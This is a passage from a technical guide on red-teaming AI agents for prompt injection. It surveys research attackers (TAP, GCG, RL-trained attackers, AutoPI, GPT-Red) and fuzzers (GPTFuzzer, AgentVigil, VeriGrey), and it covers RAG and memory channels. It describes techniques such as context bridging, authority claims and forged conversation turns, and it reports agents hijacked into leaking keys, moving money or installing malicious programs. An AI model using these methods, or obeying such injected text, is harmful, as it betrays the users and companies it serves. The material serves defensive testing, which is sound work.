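In a small comparison, optimising for a sentence of agreement from the model succeeded about 13% of the time, while optimising for the exact harmful tool call succeeded about 5% of the time. Tool calls are harder to target because they are long and one wrong character can invalidate them. The software also has to reject candidates that tokenise differently inside a real document, because the model would then never receive the optimised sequence.

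The gradient contributed little in a test by Hofer and colleagues, who replaced step 4 with random proposals and left everything else unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a token is a large one, so the prediction is often wrong. GCG may therefore not be the strongest attack available to testers who have the weights.

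### What the comparison found

Hofer and colleagues tested both methods on 80 task pairs, made from five user tasks and four injection tasks in each of AgentDojo's four environments. The table gives the share of all runs that succeeded.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, single task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, single task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

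GCG could not run on GPT-5, whose weights are not public, so its last two figures come from strings made for open models.

The universal attacks did as well as the ones tailored to each task, even though the universal search used only 18 training pairs. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimising over several tasks keeps the search from settling on a text that suits only one of them. But in the travel environment, which they kept out of the training pairs, the universal TAP attacks worked on Qwen3-4B and never on GPT-5.

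Results also depend on the attacking model. Universal TAP succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 45.2% of runs with GPT-5 as the attacker, but in only 10.7% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the tester used a weak attacker, so a report should always name the attacking model.

Hofer and colleagues also report 30% for GPT-5 on a measure they call Success@N, with N = 4. This is the share of task pairs in which at least one attack succeeds within N separate rounds of optimisation and evaluation. The figure is too high for four attempts that each succeed about 5% of the time, but each round ran its text six times, so every pair faced 24 runs. The 30% probably counts every pair in which any of the 24 succeeded.

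The figures are consistent on that reading. The universal attacks succeeded in about 90 of 1,920 runs, spread over 24 of the 80 pairs. The single-task attacks had almost the same average success rate but broke only 11 of the pairs, or about 14%. On those pairs they succeeded in about a third of runs, compared with about one in six for the universal attacks on the pairs they broke. An attacker who can send only one email would prefer the single-task pattern, while one who can write to many companies would prefer the universal one.

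Hofer and colleagues also took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The strings worked on larger Qwen models in 22% to 36% of runs, but on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in less than 2%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the universal strings worked in 7.7% of runs. So an attacker can't simply optimise a string on a small open model and expect it to work on another company's frontier model. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only for GCG strings. TAP's readable texts may transfer better, because a plausible invoice depends much less on one model's quirks than a string of odd tokens does.

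### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

TAP and GCG restart their search for every new injection or set of tasks. The alternative is to train a language model to write injections, after which each new sample takes seconds. RL-Hammer and PISmith do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

For each injection task, the attacker writes a group of candidates. The software runs the agent on each and gives a reward $r$ of 1 if the agent carried out the injection task and 0 if it did not. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

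$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 candidates succeed, each success gets $A \approx 1.73$ and each failure $A \approx -0.58$. Training then raises the probability of the successful texts and lowers the probability of the rest. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal. Very resistant targets are therefore hard to train against, so one newer attacker, Climbing the Hill, trains on a series of increasingly robust targets.

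This reward doesn't favour new ideas over old ones, so once the attacker finds a trick that works, repeating it is the easiest way to earn more. Researchers call the resulting narrow range of outputs mode collapse. PISmith adds a bonus for less predictable wording, but reduces it once the attacker succeeds often enough. RL-Hammer tried rewarding candidates for differing from each other in wording or in embedding, a numerical summary of a text's meaning, but found that the attacker could collect this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text in front of the same trick.

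### More successful attacks, weaker training data

Developers often use successful samples to retrain the model they succeeded against, so that it learns to ignore them. He and colleagues tested whether the attacker that breaks more tasks also produces better training data. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small open models on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer broke 33.39% of the pairs at least once and collected 4,282 successful injections. PISmith broke 68.75% and collected 7,132.

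They then retrained the models on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo task pairs with three attacks not used in training: a template that imitates chat markers, TAP, and a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines earlier attempts. The table gives the number of pairs on which the most successful attack hijacked the agent. Supervised retraining teaches the model to copy the actions it took when there was no injection, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

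| Model | Retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the less robust agent in three of the four settings, all except supervised retraining of Qwen3-4B. He et al. think that PISmith's extra successes came mostly from applying the same few techniques to more tasks. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick can learn to resist only that trick.

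The test is small, and three of the four gaps amount to one or two task pairs. Even the largest gap, 19 against 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally robust and the results were independent samples. He and colleagues also chose the 40 pairs from cases in which fixed templates had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B, so the counts are not estimates of how often an attack would succeed in general.

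A second possible explanation is that some of the agents had become less capable. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 54.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks, compared with 60.8% after PISmith's. An agent that follows fewer of the instructions it reads, whoever wrote them, will also obey fewer injections. The experiment shows that the number of successful samples is a poor measure of their value as training data, but it doesn't establish why.

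He and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by counting techniques. A language model explains how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A mathematical procedure then reduces thousands of these explanations to 32 basic techniques, chosen so that a combination of a few can approximate any explanation in the collection. Another language model rates how fully the known techniques account for a new injection, on an explainability score (ES) from 0 to 1. An injection that rewords an old trick scores close to 1, and one that uses a new technique scores close to 0.

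If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, its collection should explain more and more unseen attacks. He et al. checked this with the template that imitates chat markers. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine checkpoints. The scoring is a weak point because a language model assigns the scores and nobody has compared its judgements with those of human readers.

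PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues propose, turns the score into an additional reward:

$$r_{cov} = s \times (1 - ES)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, so an attacker earns this reward only if its text works and uses a technique that is not yet in the collection. The software rebuilds the list of techniques every 25 training steps, which stops the attacker from earning the reward repeatedly for one discovery. PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith. After Qwen3-4B was retrained on PIPETTE's samples, the best of the three attacks hijacked it on 8 of the 40 pairs when the retraining used reinforcement learning and on 1 when it was supervised. The counts for Llama-3.1-8B were 4 and 2. Each of these counts is the lowest for its model and retraining method. They fit the explanation about variety, although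 PIPETTE's collection on Qwen3-4B was also the largest, at 8,299 injections.

### Counting techniques with a fixed list

PIPETTE derives its techniques from whichever attacks it finds, so two teams using it would get different lists. Damianakis and Psounis instead use their own published catalogue, PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how attackers construct them. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classes cover injections that override the user's task, disguise the source of the text, obscure the wording, apply social pressure, invent a fictional situation, or dictate the form of the reply.

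The attack program AutoPI prompts a language model to write an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. When an injection fails, the same model diagnoses the reason from a record of the run and writes a new version within the same sub-technique. The program requires no training and no access to the target's weights.

Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage by having a language model label the techniques in the first successful injection from each broken scenario, in three independent readings. The model is given only the injection's text, so an intended technique does not count if AutoPI did not use it. A technique is covered if it appears in at least one successful injection. Changing capital letters or adding filler does not increase coverage, because the technique stays the same.

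AutoPI was compared with other attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates were measured with roughly the same total computation for each attacker. PIMiner, one of the attackers, builds a library of strategies before the test.

| Attacker | Techniques covered, out of 34 | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, refining one template | 20 | 68.2% |
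| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 31 | 42.9% |

The attacker that broke the most scenarios was also very repetitive, with over 99% of its successful injections including a claim of authority. The two AutoPI rows show the same trade-off between success and variety within one program. A tester who wants to show that an agent is vulnerable should refine whatever already works, while one who wants to find all its weaknesses, or collect training data, has to try the alternatives.

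AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it searches the same catalogue that provides the score. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared the injections' embeddings, without using the catalogue. On this measure, AutoPI led on the scenarios that the original template could not break. Over all scenarios, PIMiner matched it on one embedding model and beat it on another. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant target, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios and its two closest rivals broke 5 each, so its claimed lead in coverage there is based on very few texts.

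Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, in which the injected text imitates a turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also use this technique, but its search evidently did not pursue it far enough. A tester of the office assistant should therefore report which techniques the samples covered as well as how many samples succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet retrained a model on AutoPI's samples, so it remains open whether wider coverage by their measure makes an agent more robust.

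### GPT-Red and self-play

OpenAI has applied the same idea on a much larger scale. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel and colleagues had already rewarded an attacker for differing from its own past attempts. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a trained attacker that looks for weaknesses in OpenAI's browser agent. On 15 July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* reported the latest version, GPT-Red.

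OpenAI trains GPT-Red by self-play, at the same time as a varied group of defending models. As the defenders learn to resist an attack, it becomes less effective and GPT-Red has to find another. The variety of defenders matters because, according to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. Few other testers could afford this training, which OpenAI says used as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a basic language model into a finished assistant.

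The practice scenarios include fraudulent payment instructions, forwarded access keys and disabled two-factor authentication, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. In another test, GPT-Red took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders. The gap between 84% and 13% is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each side had, since a program can try far more texts than a person in the same time.

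OpenAI adds GPT-Red's attacks to the training of its production models. It reports that, on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. That could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 6% to 1%. Because the benchmark tests direct injection, the figure does not show how well the model would handle a fraudulent invoice in the employee's mailbox. Damianakis and Psounis found no public code for GPT-Red, so outside researchers cannot repeat these measurements or use the attacker on their own agents.

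## How does fuzzing find injections that templates miss?

A company without OpenAI's computing budget can still improve on fixed templates by fuzzing, which is automated testing that changes inputs, runs them and keeps the promising ones for further changes. Fuzzing can start from templates, and it needs neither a trained attacker nor the target's weights. Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990 in a study of the reliability of Unix programs.

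### The loop

A fuzzer for ordinary software, such as a program that opens images, repeats the last four of these steps:

1. Seed: the tester supplies some starting inputs, here a few valid image files.
2. Mutate: the fuzzer picks one file and changes it, for instance by flipping some bits.
3. Run: it gives the changed file to the program.
4. Score: it checks whether the program crashed and which parts of the code ran.
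5. Keep: it adds the file to the seeds if the file caused something new, and otherwise discards it.

A file that passes a program's first check without causing a crash reveals no defect, but it gives a fuzzer a better starting point than a file the program rejects at once. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) explains that fuzzers reach code far beyond the validation checks by making many small changes to files that pass the first one.

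Fuzzers usually measure novelty by code coverage. The fuzzer adds light logging to the program and keeps a table whose cells stand for jumps between blocks of code. According to *BullsEye* (2026), an input counts as interesting if it changes any cell compared with the coverage known so far. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a service that applies this form of grey-box testing to open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects.

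### Why code coverage says little about an agent

In ordinary software, a new branch usually means a new behaviour. Zhang and colleagues argue that this link is much weaker in an agent, because the language model's output determines what happens. The surrounding code only reads that output, looks up the named tool, runs it and appends the result. An agent may execute the same lines whether it reads a file or overwrites it. The office assistant could summarise an email or ask the payment agent for £4,800 with the same coverage of its main loop. A coverage-guided fuzzer would soon stop finding new coverage and discard the texts that came closest to working.

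Fuzzers for language models mutate text by using another language model to rewrite it, because flipping bits in an email produces gibberish, which the target model will probably ignore. Scoring is also harder. A hijacked agent doesn't crash, so the fuzzer needs an oracle, such as a check of the simulated ledger, to detect a successful attack.

### From jailbreaks to injections

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) first applied the loop to jailbreaks. Its seeds were 77 human-written templates, each with a gap for a prohibited question. ChatGPT mutated them by writing a similar template, combining two, adding text at the beginning, shortening one or rephrasing one. A small classifier, trained on hand-labelled replies, judged whether the target had answered the question. The fuzzer kept only templates that succeeded.

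It also needs a rule for choosing which seed to mutate next. If it always takes the most successful one, it may spend its whole budget on variants of a single idea. A standard compromise gives each seed the score

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward so far, $n$ the number of times the fuzzer has chosen it, $N$ the total number of rounds and $c$ a constant. The second term grows for seeds that the fuzzer has neglected. Suppose $N = 100$ and $c = 0.5$. A seed with an average reward of 0.5 after 40 choices scores 0.74, while a seed with an average of 0.2 after only 3 choices scores 0.96, so the fuzzer tries the weaker one again.

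Yu and colleagues refined this by arranging the templates in a tree, with each mutant below its parent. Their method sometimes selects an older template instead of its latest descendant, and it reduces the reward when the line of descent is long. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template found with random selection worked on 37% of the questions. Selecting with the formula raised this to 55%, and selecting with the tree raised it to 60%.

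All 77 human-written templates had failed on 46 of the 100 questions put to that model. Starting from the five best templates, the fuzzer succeeded on all 46, using an average of about 22 queries per question. Starting only from templates that had never worked on the model, it still succeeded on 21 questions within the limit of 500 queries each. So a failed template may be only a few changes away from a working one. However, the mutated templates tend to keep the wording and structure of the human-written ones, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles to find new patterns of attack. The models tested are also from 2023.

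*PromptFuzz* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) tests direct prompt injection against GPT-3.5 protected by instructions from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players defend an access code and try to break into each other's accounts. The fuzzer first briefly tries every seed and every kind of mutation to find which work best. It then concentrates on those and gives the model that writes the mutations examples of earlier successes. If a new text fails against too many defences, the fuzzer abandons it before trying the rest.

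In this experiment, all 80 human-written seeds failed to extract the code from 38 of the 150 defences in one set, and all failed to force a chosen reply from 30 of the 150 in another. Fuzzing, which started from those seeds, broke 68% of the 38 and 97% of the 30.

Part of this advantage comes from the number of attempts. In the main experiment, the fuzzer had up to 150,000 queries for each set, at a cost of about US$30. That allowed about 1,000 attempts per defence, compared with 80 from the human seeds. But the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole advantage. When Yu and colleagues adapted GPTFuzzer to the same task with the same budget, its best text extracted the code from 35.3% of the defences, compared with 64.9% for PromptFuzz's best. Both fuzzers attacked a model that only replies, so the results don't show what an agent with tools would do.

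### AgentVigil: one bit of feedback per run

An outside attacker who plants text in an email usually learns only whether the attack worked, for example when the stolen file arrives. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box fuzzer for indirect injection that works under this restriction. The difficulty is that a pass/fail result gives little feedback, because it doesn't show which of the many early failures came closest to working.

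AgentVigil makes the feedback less sparse in two ways. It starts with a collection of templates from research papers and online sources, so that some of them work from the beginning. It also runs each new text on a sample of tasks and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{tasks tried}} + C \times \frac{\text{tasks broken for the first time}}{\text{tasks tried}}$$

The constant $C$ sets the weight of the bonus for breaking tasks that no earlier text had broken. With $C = 1$ and 20 tasks, a text that breaks five tasks, two of them for the first time, scores 0.35. A text that breaks six tasks, all broken before, scores 0.30, so the fuzzer ranks the first text higher. The bonus measures coverage of tasks rather than of code.

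AgentVigil selects seeds with a rule much like GPTFuzzer's, which adds a bonus for seeds it has rarely chosen. Each new text also counts as a visit to each of its ancestors, so the bonus shrinks for a family of texts that the fuzzer has explored thoroughly. AgentVigil uses the same five kinds of mutation as GPTFuzzer.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentVigil for ten rounds, with three new texts per round, against an AgentDojo agent based on o3-mini. AgentDojo's handcrafted attacks succeeded on 38% of the 142 tasks used for fuzzing, AgentVigil's seed templates on 63%, and its final texts on 71%. The seed templates therefore accounted for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained over the handcrafted attacks. When the researchers used AgentDojo's own attacks as seeds instead, progress stopped after about four rounds. A tester with limited time may gain more from collecting varied seeds than from running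 the fuzzer longer.

The five highest-scoring texts were also tested on 173 tasks not used during fuzzing and on other models. A task counts as broken if any of the five texts succeeds on it.

| Model behind the agent | Handcrafted attacks | AgentVigil's texts from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The texts transferred well to new tasks but not to every model. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did worse than the handcrafted attacks they were supposed to improve on. A company that changes its agent's model should therefore run the fuzzer again rather than reuse old findings.

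### VeriGrey: the tool log as feedback

A company that tests its own agent can read the log of tool calls, so it can learn more from each run than whether the attack succeeded. VeriGrey, a fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, uses this log in place of code coverage.

The tester first wraps each of the agent's tools in a small piece of logging code. When the model calls a tool, the wrapper records its name and arguments, adds the call to the list for that run, and then lets the tool work as usual. In Python this takes one added line at each place where the agent calls a tool. The fuzzer then works on one user task and all the injection tasks of that environment:

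1. It puts each injection task into a standard template, runs the agent on each result and stores the sequence of tool calls.
2. It chooses a seed and decides how many variants to make of it.
3. A language model writes a variant, and the agent runs the user's task with this text in the place where an outsider could write.
4. If the oracle shows that the agent carried out the injection task, the fuzzer saves the text as a vulnerability.
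5. If the attack failed but produced a sequence of calls that no earlier run had produced, the fuzzer keeps the text as a seed.
6. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

VeriGrey differs from GPTFuzzer mainly in step 5, where it keeps a failure if it made the agent do something new. GPTFuzzer discards failures. TAP ranks them by a language model's score, whereas VeriGrey uses a log to decide which to keep.

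In step 3, the mutating model receives the injection task, the user's task, the failed text and the calls that followed it. It is instructed to invent a situation in which the injected task is necessary to complete the user's task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. For example, an attacker who wants an agent to read a secret file while it repairs a program would claim that the repair depends on the file's contents. The injections that worked on GPT-5 used the same kind of disguise.

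The mutating model can also use the tool log to diagnose a failed injection. If the agent ignored the injection and did only the user's task, the injection needs a more convincing link to that task. If the agent tried the injected task and failed, the injection needs clearer directions.

### One round with numbers

A seed earns one further mutation for each of three things: it made the agent call a new tool, produced a new transition from one tool to another, or produced a new sequence as a whole. Suppose the fuzzer is testing the office assistant while it summarises the morning's email, with the £4,800 transfer as the injection task. Two failed texts have left these sequences in the log:

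- list inbox → read email → read email
- list inbox → read email → search files

The table compares four possible next results with those two sequences.

| Calls after the new text | New tool? | New transition? | New sequence? | Further mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List inbox → read email → search files | No | No | No | None; the fuzzer discards it |
| List inbox → read email → read email → search files | No | No | Yes | 1 |
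| List inbox → search files → read email | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| List inbox → read email → message payment agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Suppose that, in the last row, the payment agent asked for an invoice number and no money moved. The ledger shows a failed attack, so a fuzzer that checks only for success or failure would rank this text no higher than the other three. VeriGrey makes three variants of it. Because the log shows that the assistant contacted the payment agent, the mutating model can keep the story and add an invoice number.

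The result depends on what counts as the same call. Zhang and colleagues label each call with the tool's name and arguments. Read strictly, this means that searching for a different word would create a new sequence, so the fuzzer would keep almost everything. If only the names counted, a payment to a regular supplier would look the same as one to the attacker. For the office assistant, a sensible compromise would be to record the tool's name and whether the recipient is inside or outside the company. No version of the log would help with an attack that makes the assistant misreport a contract in its summary, because it needs no unusual call.

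### What the experiment found

Zhang and colleagues ran VeriGrey and a black-box fuzzer on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with three models. Each combination of fuzzer, user task and model was a separate campaign of at most 100 runs, for 582 campaigns in all. A campaign covered 8.7 injection tasks on average, which allowed about 11 runs for each. The table gives the share of injection tasks that the agent carried out at least once in a campaign, according to AgentDojo's checks.

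| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 points |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 points |

The 33% gain on GPT-4.1 reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, and the success rate nearly doubled. A campaign counts as successful if even one attempt works, so these figures are much higher than the chance that a single hostile email would work.

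To find out where the gain came from, the researchers switched off each of the two main ideas in turn, with GPT-4.1 as the model. AgentDojo's difficulty labels reflect the number of steps and the sensitivity of the action.

| Version | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Without tool feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
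| Without context bridging | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| Black-box fuzzer | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |

Removing the feedback lowered VeriGrey's success rate by 11.1 points. The paper reports that removing context bridging lowered it by 25.8 points, although the rates it prints differ by 26.7. Most of the gain therefore came from better wording. With the feedback but without the bridging, VeriGrey was only 6.3 points ahead of the black-box fuzzer. A plausible reason is that the log contains little useful information while the agent keeps ignoring the injection.

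The feedback mattered most for hard tasks, where the success rate fell by half without it. Hard tasks usually take several steps, so the fuzzer has more partial progress to detect and keep. The benefit could come from choosing better seeds or from giving the mutating model a record of what the agent did. The test can't separate these two uses of the log, because the version without feedback uses no information from the tool calls.

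### Weaknesses of the comparison

AgentVigil's code was not public at the time, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the black-box fuzzer as a simpler program inspired by it. Their fuzzer keeps every new text, mutates each seed once and has no scoring. It also starts from a single standard template, whereas most of AgentVigil's improvement came from its varied starting collection. VeriGrey's 33-point lead is therefore over almost undirected rewriting, and its lead over AgentVigil could be smaller.

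In each campaign, the same model wrote the attacks and ran the agent under attack, so GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lower rate on Gemini could mean that it resists injections better or that it writes worse ones. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because TAP's success also depended heavily on the attacking model. Ranking the three models would require testing them all with the same attacker. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two fuzzers on a single model.

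Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating any campaigns, although both the mutations and the agent's behaviour vary randomly. A gap of 33 points over 97 campaigns is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gaps are less certain because the injection tasks within a campaign share seeds and a budget, so they are not independent tests.

VeriGrey also depends on a tester who knows the user's task, can repeat it 100 times and sees every tool call. The outsider who writes to our employee has none of these advantages. Zhang and colleagues present the tool as a way for defenders to find weaknesses before release. A successful test shows that a working injection exists for a given task, but not how easily an outsider would find it. They also ran VeriGrey against four common defences, and it outperformed the black-box fuzzer under each.

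### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues then tried VeriGrey on two agents in everyday use. One was Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which runs on the programmer's computer. The user asked it to repair a real bug and then run a security scan with an outside tool that the attacker controlled. The ten injection tasks included leaking a secret file and extracting login keys, and each was limited to about ten runs. VeriGrey succeeded at nine tasks and the black-box fuzzer at six.

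The difference came entirely from the five hard tasks, which require access outside the project folder. VeriGrey succeeded at four of them and the black-box fuzzer at one. Gemini CLI restricts many of its tools to the project folder, but not the tool that runs commands. When the injected task was to extract the login keys, the agent twice accepted it but failed to complete it. The agent tried a different command each time, and a later one worked. Scoring only on success would have given those two failed attempts no credit.

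The only task on which both fuzzers failed was installing a scheduled job that downloads and runs a program. The agent first needed to install the scheduling software, and no injection included this step. The attacks failed for lack of that instruction, which is weaker protection than a refusal by the agent. The test used one user task and ten injection tasks. The researchers let the agent act without asking for confirmation, so a programmer who reviewed each command before approving it might have stopped some of the attacks.

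OpenClaw is a personal assistant that users extend with skills. A skill is a small program with a written description, and anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub can publish one in OpenClaw's public registry. The description is an entry point, like any other tool's description. Zhang and colleagues chose ten skills from 74 that security scanners had flagged, selecting ones whose harmful behaviour they could observe in the agent's record. They then used VeriGrey to rewrite each skill in up to 20 runs.

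| Model behind OpenClaw | Original skills that caused harm | Skills that caused harm after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The original published skills would have made all three models look safe. The rewritten ones presented the harmful installation as a normal part of using the skill, such as a routine first step or part of an invented usage example. In one case, OpenClaw's output identified the description as a probable attack, but the agent kept running commands and eventually ran the attacker's. A tester who counts such a warning as resistance would wrongly record this attack as having failed.

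These models are newer than those in the AgentDojo experiment, so the weakness isn't confined to older systems. But the ten skills are not a random sample, and eight involve the same kind of harm, a malicious installation. Rewriting helped, but without a black-box fuzzer for comparison, it's unclear how much the tool log contributed.

### Other things to mutate

VeriGrey changes only the hostile text, but the same loop can vary other parts of a test. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies grey-box fuzzing to workflows that combine several tools. U-Fuzz, the program in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), uses a question and a copy of the agent's memory as its seed. It can change either one without altering the original memory.

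*PI-Hunter* (2026) addresses the opposite situation, where someone may already have hidden an instruction in the agent's documents or web pages and the tester doesn't know where. The program varies the test cases until the agent comes across the hidden text. An evaluator provides feedback by checking the record of each run for signs of an injection, such as unusual tool use or a departure from the user's request. The program also revises its mutation methods, combining those that have worked before. For the office assistant, this search could reveal an injection that has sat in the shared documents for months because nobody has asked the question that retrieves it.

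## How are user inputs, retrieval and memory tested?

An instruction in the shared documents has no effect until a search brings it to the model. Text in the user's message reaches the model immediately, while a note in the agent's memory may not reach it for weeks. For each channel, the tester therefore has to check both whether the hostile text reached the model and what the agent did with it.

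### Direct input

Anyone who controls the user's input channel can send the model any text that the input box accepts and no filter removes. In the office, the attacker might be an employee who wants to see a salary file or a stranger with a stolen password. The attack succeeds if the assistant breaks the developer's rules or exceeds the account's permissions. The tester records every tool call as well as the reply, because an assistant can open the file and then refuse to discuss it.

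This attacker sees each reply and can try again, unlike an outsider who sends an email. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) models the effect of repeated attempts. If an attempt makes the model produce a harmful response with probability $q$, and the filter misses that response with probability $\beta$, the attempt succeeds with probability $q\beta$. For $q = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this is 1%, but the probability that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is about 95%.

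Standard refusals make this search easier because an automated attacker can recognise and discard them, then concentrate on the other replies. When Soosahabi and Namsani replaced refusals with harmless replies that looked like compliance, the estimated upper limit on the attack success rate fell by up to two orders of magnitude on jailbreak benchmarks. This defence works only if the attacker can't easily check the outcome. An employee who asks for a salary file, for example, knows at once whether it has opened. A language model that judges a test from the replies could also misclassify the harmless ones as successful attacks. Because the attacker can keep trying, a report on direct input should state the number of attempts per case.

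### Uploads and hidden text

When an honest user uploads a file, the attacker is often the file's author. For example, an employee might upload a supplier's contract and ask for a summary. Software first converts the file into the text or images that the model reads. White text on a white background, a comment or a hidden spreadsheet column may survive this conversion even though the employee never sees it. Web pages can hide text in similar ways. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) lists HTML comments, metadata and text made invisible by the page's styling.

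Testers can start by putting a different harmless code word in each part of a test file and checking which ones appear in the converted text. They then place the injection in those parts. If the converter drops comments, an injection in a comment will always fail, whether or not the model is vulnerable. Each file type needs its own check because it may have its own converter.

### Forged history and attacks over several turns

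The application resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message. If it accepts this history from the user's browser, a hostile user can rewrite it. For example, the user could insert a reply in which the assistant agreed to release a salary file. To test this, the tester sends an edited history and checks whether the server uses it. Keeping the history on the server fixes the flaw without changing the model.

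An attacker can imitate earlier conversation turns inside a message or a document even when the server is secure, so this technique needs a separate test. Google used it when testing Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some attacks need several real turns. The hostile employee might first ask which folders exist, then ask for the titles in the finance folder, and finally ask for the third document in full. A filter that reads each message separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. The assistant also rereads its own replies, so after it makes a small concession, the next request can look like a continuation of work it has already agreed to. A test that sends only one message in an empty conversation will miss these attacks.

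The tester should therefore treat the whole conversation as one test case, limit its length, and have an attacking model generate each message based on the previous reply. PyRIT can automate such conversations. As a control, the tester sends the final message alone in a new conversation. If the attack still works, the earlier turns weren't necessary.

### Retrieval has two conditions

Companies often connect a model to a large document collection through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software computes an embedding for each document and for the user's question, and gives the model the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

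An attacker may be able to add a document to the retrieval corpus through an ordinary channel. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the examples of a public web page that the company indexes, a product review and a support ticket. One such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that inspects only the user's message will miss it.

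For the attack to work, the search must return the planted document, and the model must then obey it. If $R$ is the first event and $O$ the second,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(R) \times P(O \mid R)$$

Suppose a contractor plants a document in the office's shared files, and the tester asks the assistant 200 realistic questions about contracts. The search returns the document for 60 of them, so $P(R) = 0.30$. The assistant obeys it in 24 of those 60, so $P(O \mid R) = 0.40$. The attack success rate over all questions is $0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.12$, or 12%.

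A tester who pasted the document into the prompt would have reported 40%. That figure measures the model's resistance once it has the document, while the 12% also depends on how well this attacker's text matched the questions. If a better-written document were retrieved for 95% of the questions and the model behaved as before, the rate would rise to 38%. A low overall rate is therefore weak protection if it depends on poor retrieval of the attacker's document.

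### PoisonedRAG

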